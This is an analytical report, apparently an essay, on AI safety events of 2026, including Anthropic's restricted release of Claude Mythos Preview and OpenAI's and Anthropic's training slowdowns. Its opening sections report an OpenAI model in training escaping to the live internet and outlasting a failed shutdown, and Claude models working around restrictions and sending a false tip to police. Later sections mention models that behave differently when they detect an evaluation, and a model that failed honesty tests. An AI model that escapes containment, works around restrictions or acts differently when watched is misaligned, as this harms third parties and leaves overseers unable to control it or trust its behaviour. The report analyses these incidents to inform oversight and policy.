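On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI meant it to practise searching a stored copy of the web, but the model found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after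 a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

OpenAI had a safety case for this training, meaning a structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the breach, but detection did not stop it.

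This was OpenAI's second such failure in about three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had strengthened its testing systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, but the upgrades proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then delayed other training of its most capable models.

Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, which the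 police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The company described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI's monitoring caught the breach in 15 minutes because the company was watching for that kind of failure. The police tip suggests that failures can last longer where a company isn't watching closely. The false tip was a minor harm, but it could have become a serious one if an officer had acted on it.

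### Warnings or hidden mines

The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than the mine Karnofsky imagined, and the companies survived them, described them publicly and changed their procedures. People learn from accidents in aviation and medicine in much the same way, whereas a racer who hits a mine normally has no chance to learn from it.

Learning from small failures works only if they have the same causes as the large ones. A gap in a network restriction is a useful warning because a more dangerous model could escape through the same gap. Small failures are less useful as warnings if a capable, misaligned system would recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity, since such a system might produce very few of them beforehand. The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody found, so they probably make models look easier to catch than they are.

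The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for either view. Suppose the chance of getting to the end of 2026 safely was 95% if the hidden-danger view is right, and almost 100% if the opposite view is right. Someone who began with even odds should now put the hidden-danger view at about 49%. These numbers are illustrative, but hardly anyone who worries about misalignment was so confident of disaster by 2026 that its absence should change their mind.

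### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single decisive hazard. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They think it could transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic measures. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

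Their argument depends on separating what a model can do from what people do with it. Companies have to turn a new method into a product, and then workers and institutions have to change their habits. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Safety slows adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not let the cars learn by crashing.

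On this view, society has time to find and fix most problems. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. The failure was bad, but people discovered it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb failures nobody predicted. They think drastic restrictions meant to control a superintelligence would do real harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

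The laboratory trial is strong evidence for part of their case. They had warned that high test scores overstate what a technology can do in practice, and models that outscored virologists barely helped beginners with lab work. The 2026 incidents also count in their favour, because the damage was small and ordinary institutions and a spam filter dealt with some of it.

The incidents fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. OpenAI's model reached the internet while it was still in training, and Claude's false tip came from Anthropic's own work, not a customer's. They could fairly reply that giving an agent access to real systems is already a kind of deployment. But then the slow spread of products through the economy offers less protection, because a developer can expose the world to a model before selling it to anyone.

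The evidence on test awareness also fits their view poorly. Most technologies do not behave better when they detect an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but only because engineers had programmed them to cheat on emissions tests. Some Anthropic and OpenAI models also act differently when they detect signs of an evaluation, but nobody at either company set out to build them that way.

The two sides disagree most about how much damage an AI system could do before anyone stopped it. In September, OpenAI's model was loose for about two and three-quarter hours. If no system can do irreparable harm in that time, companies can keep learning from failures like this one, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. OpenAI avoided serious harm, but its network restriction and automatic shutdown had both failed, so the outcome depended on what the model happened to do with its access.

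## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the use of AI for defence

The harm an AI system can do if it escapes human control depends partly on how many security holes it finds in other people's software. Patching those holes was Karnofsky's example of defensive deployment. Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company was mainly worried about human attackers, such as criminals and hostile states, but a patch also keeps out a misaligned AI system.

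### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before other AI developers had a similar model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners in this programme: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

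Some of the flaws were very old. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits, which are working attacks based on a known flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, according to company figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that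 the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Any company that builds a better coding model might therefore also make it better at hacking.

### Why so few flaws were patched

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. It tracks the flaws found in these projects on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which showed the following totals on 2 November.

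| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and less than 2% of all candidate flaws. The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside check.

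In May, about 6% of the reported flaws (97 of 1,596) had known patches, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November there were 629 known patches, but even if all of them had been for flaws reported by 22 May, most of those flaws would still have had no known fix. Anthropic may be missing some patches, since maintainers do not always announce them.

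A patch also doesn't protect anyone until they install it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the project has a fix, even if most users are still running the old version.

Checking and patching became the bottleneck because people still did most of that work. For each candidate flaw, a security firm or Anthropic had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was, look for an existing fix and write a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, had to design a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Between 22 May and 2 November, reported flaws increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three.

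Companies fixed their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The open-source dashboard leaves out this work, so the 12% figure understates what Glasswing achieved overall, though it is a fair measure of how the programme went for open-source software that depends on volunteers.

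Anthropic's spending did not match the problem well. Its model credits were worth up to 25 times its donations to open-source security groups, though partners could use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the patches to users.

### How long the head start lasted

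OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. GPT-5.5 roughly matched an early internal version of Mythos Preview but not the stronger version that Anthropic's partners used.

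If the trend had continued, OpenAI would have needed about four more months to catch up. On 1 September, a little over four months after releasing GPT-5.5, it said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The two companies' measures differ, so this does not prove that Astra had matched Mythos Preview by then, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably a matter of months.

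It is harder to tell when Google caught up. In April, its Gemini 3.1 Pro was well behind Mythos Preview on several general benchmarks. NIST reported that, by late July, four publicly released closed models had completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, but this does not show when a Google model reached Mythos Preview's level.

Open-weight developers were further behind. In July, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. But it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 exploit-building tasks,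 while the best models did so on 20 on average.

Barry later estimated the gap for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the same six to seven months, they would have reached its level in October or November 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump of that spring.

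Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes security teams under strain from a wave of critical flaws that people were calling "Black October". He thought the extra people and resources going into patching were a sign that the system was working. A successful search for flaws would also produce a surge in published ones, so the surge doesn't show that attackers had gained an advantage over defenders.

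### Anthropic's wider release

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. It also said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the first model of this class that the public could use.

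The release of Fable 5 was more cautious than its timing suggests. Classifiers screen for requests involving hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks as a result. The company set its safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Cyber Daily's *Tall tales and code*. The public got most of the new model's abilities without its hacking skills, as long as nobody found a reliable way around the classifiers.

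Security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for them and moved Glasswing's members into one of these.

OpenAI also restricted Astra, planning a broad release but at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic may have made restricted release easier for a competitor to adopt, as Karnofsky hoped careful companies would. But OpenAI's own framework already required safeguards at the critical level, so it had reason to restrict Astra anyway.

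### Whether the restriction was marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a prominent security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator that now looks harmless. It also noted that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of its competitors'.

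Garrity (2026) gave the sceptics more evidence by auditing Anthropic's published records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The dashboard also listed 421 patches, but the detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity's employer sells information about security flaws, but anyone could check these figures.

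Willison, a software developer, agreed that such a warning creates buzz but thought the caution was justified. He checked the OpenBSD patch and found that the code it fixed was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who said AI-written security reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good.

Epoch AI's evidence supports part of each position. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear, because Anthropic's credits paid for a far larger search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, whose code people had already checked intensively, it reported five problems, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

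Anthropic probably overstated how severe the flaws were and how new the ability to find them was. But attackers need exploits to turn flaws into attacks, and the part of the case for restricting the model that concerns exploits holds up well. Anthropic could have had a sound reason for its decision and also enjoyed the publicity.

### Who received protection

The launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to the model through their cloud services. Organisations in power, water and healthcare were poorly represented until the June expansion, although an attack on them could kill people.

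Starting with large software companies made practical sense because a fix by Apple or Microsoft can protect customers who have never heard of Glasswing, whereas a hospital can rarely repair the operating system it runs on. Limiting access to a small group also reduces the opportunities to steal or misuse it. But the benefit to downstream users is also a reason to include open-source maintainers, since large companies depend on their code. Those maintainers needed paid help with patches more than they needed additional reports.

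The harder objection is that a private company decided who would get protection first. In Karnofsky's scenario, the company with the strongest AI works alongside an outside agency. Anthropic talked to US officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work, but it was still running the access programme itself in October. Anthropic's control over access was easier to defend in April, when it had to choose quickly, than in October.

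After Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 were released, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models, according to Anthropic.

### Whether Anthropic hastened the danger

Anthropic built the capability it was helping people defend against. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, critics can argue that Anthropic brought the danger forward by seven months. Even without releasing the model, Anthropic showed every competitor that such a system was possible.

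Anthropic's best reply is that another company was about to build a similar model. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have been developing it well before then. Without Mythos Preview, the next large jump in hacking ability might have reached the public before defenders had a chance to use it. This supports sharing the model with defenders once it existed more than it supports racing to build it, because competition from Anthropic was one of OpenAI's reasons to move quickly.

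Karnofsky wanted developers to deploy AI for defence once it was safe enough. By the summer of 2026 they were using it to close security holes, but some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also breaking into other people's computers, including in the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an open letter on cyber defence in August predicted more frequent and more complicated AI attacks in the following months.

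### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

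The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how researchers used Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing those attacks gave criminals little help because neither affected systems in use, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now.

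This is close to what Karnofsky meant by selective information sharing, because the companies warned everyone but shared the dangerous details only with a small group. It is also a good example of rivals cooperating, since either company could have sought publicity by announcing its discovery alone.

Their secrecy has limits, though, because other developers now know that a strong enough model can find weaknesses, which is a valuable hint even without the method. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and according to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research. But the companies could hardly have avoided giving the hint, because few organisations will replace encryption that seems to work unless they have a reason.

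Telling the US government first also carries a risk. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it could use early knowledge of a weakness to attack. Karnofsky counted governments among the actors who might be incautious. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this because the dates are secret.

Sharing only part of the information also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Two days later the NSA called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. A second government statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the danger and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.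 The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

As with Glasswing, deploying the solution is the slow part. Every organisation has to find where it relies on the old algorithms and replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch several years from now, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and fewer engineers will probably take longer. In the meantime, attackers can record encrypted messages and read them later if they find a way to decrypt them, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied.

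## The slowdown statements and training delays of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could agree on how to announce weaknesses in encryption because neither gave up much by keeping the details secret. A company that slows down gives up far more, since it can lose customers, researchers and its position at the frontier. In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers nevertheless said that AI development should slow down, and between August and November OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training. These delays are the best evidence so far on whether rivals would slow down if a cautious company did.

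### What the rival wants

The answer depends on the rival's preferences, as two tables illustrate. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to a cautious company and the second is the payoff to its rival. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

Suppose first that both companies fear a disaster and each wants to go slowly, but only if the other does too.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
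|---|---|---|
| **Cautious company slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Cautious company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The cautious company does best by matching its rival. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 points by slowing and 3 by racing. If the rival races, the company gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both can get stuck racing for 2 points each, even though they would prefer to slow down for 4. An agreement to slow down can get them out of this, and neither has a reason to break it afterwards.

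Each company needs to trust the other to slow down. A company that puts the chance of its rival slowing at *q* expects a payoff of 4*q* from slowing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it should slow only if *q* is above two thirds. Inspectors who can confirm that the rival has slowed down make an agreement easier to reach.

Now suppose the rival cares much more about winning.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
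|---|---|---|
| **Cautious company slows** | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Cautious company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This rival does better by racing, whatever the cautious company does. If the cautious company pauses alone, its own payoff falls from 2 to 0 and the rival's rises from 2 to 5. The rival has no reason to sign an agreement to slow down, because it gets 1 if both slow and 2 if both race. A government could still persuade the rival to slow down by imposing a penalty of more than 4 points for racing.

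In an intermediate case, the rival would get 3 points if both companies slowed. It would still race if left to itself, and would break an informal promise to slow down. But it would gain from a law that bound both companies, and might even lobby for one.

Karnofsky's 2022 essay gave the more hopeful example of two companies that would each "love to move slowly" but feared that the other would not. By July 2025 he thought too many developers did not want to slow down at all, so he denied that the race was mainly a coordination problem. In February 2026 he still expected a lone pause to help Anthropic's competitors more than it helped safety. His 2022 and 2025 views are compatible, since the essay also allowed for incautious developers, but they call for different policies. If developers want to slow down, they need a way to trust one another; otherwise a government will need to make them slow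 down.

The tables leave out how long a pause lasts. A company that stops for a few weeks loses much less than one that stops for two years, so a payoff of 0 for slowing alone may be too low. The tables also leave out the danger from the company's own model. A developer that expected its next system to cause a disaster would have good reason to stop even if every rival raced ahead.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August

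OpenAI started slowing down before the September statements. On 7 August it said it would suspend work on its upcoming Astra model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it announced a broader slowdown, citing its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for hacking.

The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI had stopped it for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and its largest run was still on hold, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026). The company continued smaller runs to see how the models behaved and to test its safeguards, according to 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra was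 on sale by early September.

OpenAI used the time partly to build better monitoring. Classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That figure is not directly comparable to Karnofsky's example of a safety tax, which was 10% more effort on a whole project, but OpenAI was spending noticeable computing power on safety while a close competitor was ahead of it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety work.

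OpenAI's slowdown was a small test of how Anthropic, a rival, would respond. National news coverage, such as *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (Ruwitch, 2026), had made the slowdown widely known by 24 August. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 around the same time and announced no training delay of its own for another three months.

Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He thereby rejected an excuse Anthropic could have used, that OpenAI was responding to its own accident and other companies had no need to do the same.

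### The September statements

Altman raised the idea of a joint pause before Amodei did. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that at a company-wide meeting he discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. He thought it might be hard to get them to agree.

The next day, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) made a public proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents would do. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more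 capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought models provided plenty of evidence about how alignment goes wrong, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

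Under his plan for pacing, companies would keep improving their models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
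2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Some of this would need government help because of antitrust law.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to find ways of checking that everyone complies.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

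Axios reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within hours. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said the company did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Altman's promise is a good example of the influence Karnofsky hoped cautious developers would have. Anthropic committed to a specific practice, and within days its closest competitor publicly agreed to copy it. An outside group could have proposed the practice, but only a frontier developer can show it is willing to let inspectors into its own training. Altman has so far only made a promise, though, and OpenAI was already under pressure to show it had its models under control.

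The general endorsements are much weaker evidence. A developer that wants everyone to slow down would praise Amodei's essay, but so would one that intends to race, because it gains the most when others wait. Musk's company was also behind the leaders and could have caught up more easily if they slowed down. We cannot tell from such statements which of the two payoff tables is closer to the truth, and we learn more when a company makes a real sacrifice.

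### What each company delayed

News reports used "pause" and "delay" for several different things. The table separates them.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | What it put off | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | September | Further training of its most powerful models | Until it had strengthened its safeguards |
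| OpenAI | 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Called off |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Using each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model, as an experiment |

OpenAI's September delay followed the incident in which a model in training got onto the live internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions only this delay, which makes OpenAI's slowdown look a month shorter than it was.

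OpenAI had already finished GPT-6.1 Astra when it called off the launch. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It had also become more persistent in completing its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence and unauthorised behaviour are hard to separate, because customers want an agent that keeps trying when something blocks it, but such an agent may also look for a way around a security restriction.

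Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation from his second essay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

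Some of the coverage was confusing. Johnson's headline suggests that Anthropic delayed a model, while Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A release pause affects customers at once, whereas a pretraining delay affects them only months later, when the new model would have been ready. In the meantime, the company can keep improving and selling its existing models.

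### Who can check

People outside the companies cannot see when a training run starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. But the first reader's explanation would not require a lie, because a company could sincerely call a gap in its schedule a safety delay.

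OpenAI met the same suspicion in August. 刘 quotes people online who objected that outsiders could see no evidence for OpenAI's claims about stronger security and wondered whether other developers would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

Embedded evaluators could answer much of this. Under Amodei's proposal they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, much like the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. He justified the idea by saying that although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long document may be incomplete.

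By 30 November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They could confirm that no large pretraining run was under way and check internal plans from before November to see when the company had meant to start one. Nobody has yet published such a check. The public would also see their findings only if Anthropic allowed it, and the company had recently redacted much of the evidence in METR's report on its research.

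The September delay at OpenAI is easier to believe because it followed a failed shutdown that OpenAI described in detail and that embarrassed the company. A developer is unlikely to invent such a failure to excuse slow progress.

### How much time the delays bought

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair relative to a company's lead over its rivals. If Anthropic was three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay would halve its lead.

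Six weeks is much less impressive when compared with the work he wants done. It is about 12% of one year, the low end of his "extra year or two".

The effect on AI progress may be smaller still. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the six-week delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thought this was slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

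Each time Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This delays the point at which the new model can speed up work on its successor. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. Unlike the pretraining delay, which happens once, the wait recurs with each such model.

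Lifland expects the wait to matter more for this reason. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait through the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

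These estimates are medians from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its research model in many steps too small to be covered.

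Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. If governments later require a longer one, somebody will already know how to separate capabilities research from safety research, which is not easy when the same model writes code for both. Anthropic has so far described the wait as an experiment, so the company can end it without breaking a promise.

### How far democracies can slow down

Amodei accepts that if China does not slow down too, democratic countries can delay their own AI development only by as much time as they are ahead.

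Suppose American developers have a six-month lead, at the lower end of the estimates for late 2026, and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans delay everything by two months, they are still four months ahead, but if they delay by eight, they end up two months behind.

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping. Developers who work at half speed lose half a month of lead every month, so a six-month lead lasts a year. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. This is part of the appeal of pacing, and Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

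An American delay might also somewhat slow the Chinese companies that rely on distillation, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. A lead is worth very little if somebody steals the weights, and Anthropic is using its six weeks partly to prevent that. A short delay spent on security could protect more of the lead than it gives up.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, but he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a 12-month lead would only just cover the shortest delay he wants. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or export controls that lengthen the lead, and he supports both. The two may be hard to combine, since Washington would be asking Beijing to cooperate while trying to deny China advanced chips.

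Lifland thinks the problem is worse, because he expects alignment to need many years of slower development. If it takes five years, a lead of 6 to 12 months covers only 10% to 20% of the time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

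Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Giving up the lead looks reckless if careful engineering and another year will probably solve alignment, but the lead is worth much less if nobody will solve it for a decade, because the winner would also be building AI it could not control.

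A reader of StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why a company in Anthropic's position would continue. If the company believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if somebody else does, then stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but any developer can overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals, as Karnofsky warned in 2022. If the company overestimated its own chance by 20 points, the argument would fail.

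### Whether the companies meant it

People have long suspected Anthropic of using safety to gain an advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve an industry or one company in it. The worry is reasonable because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones.

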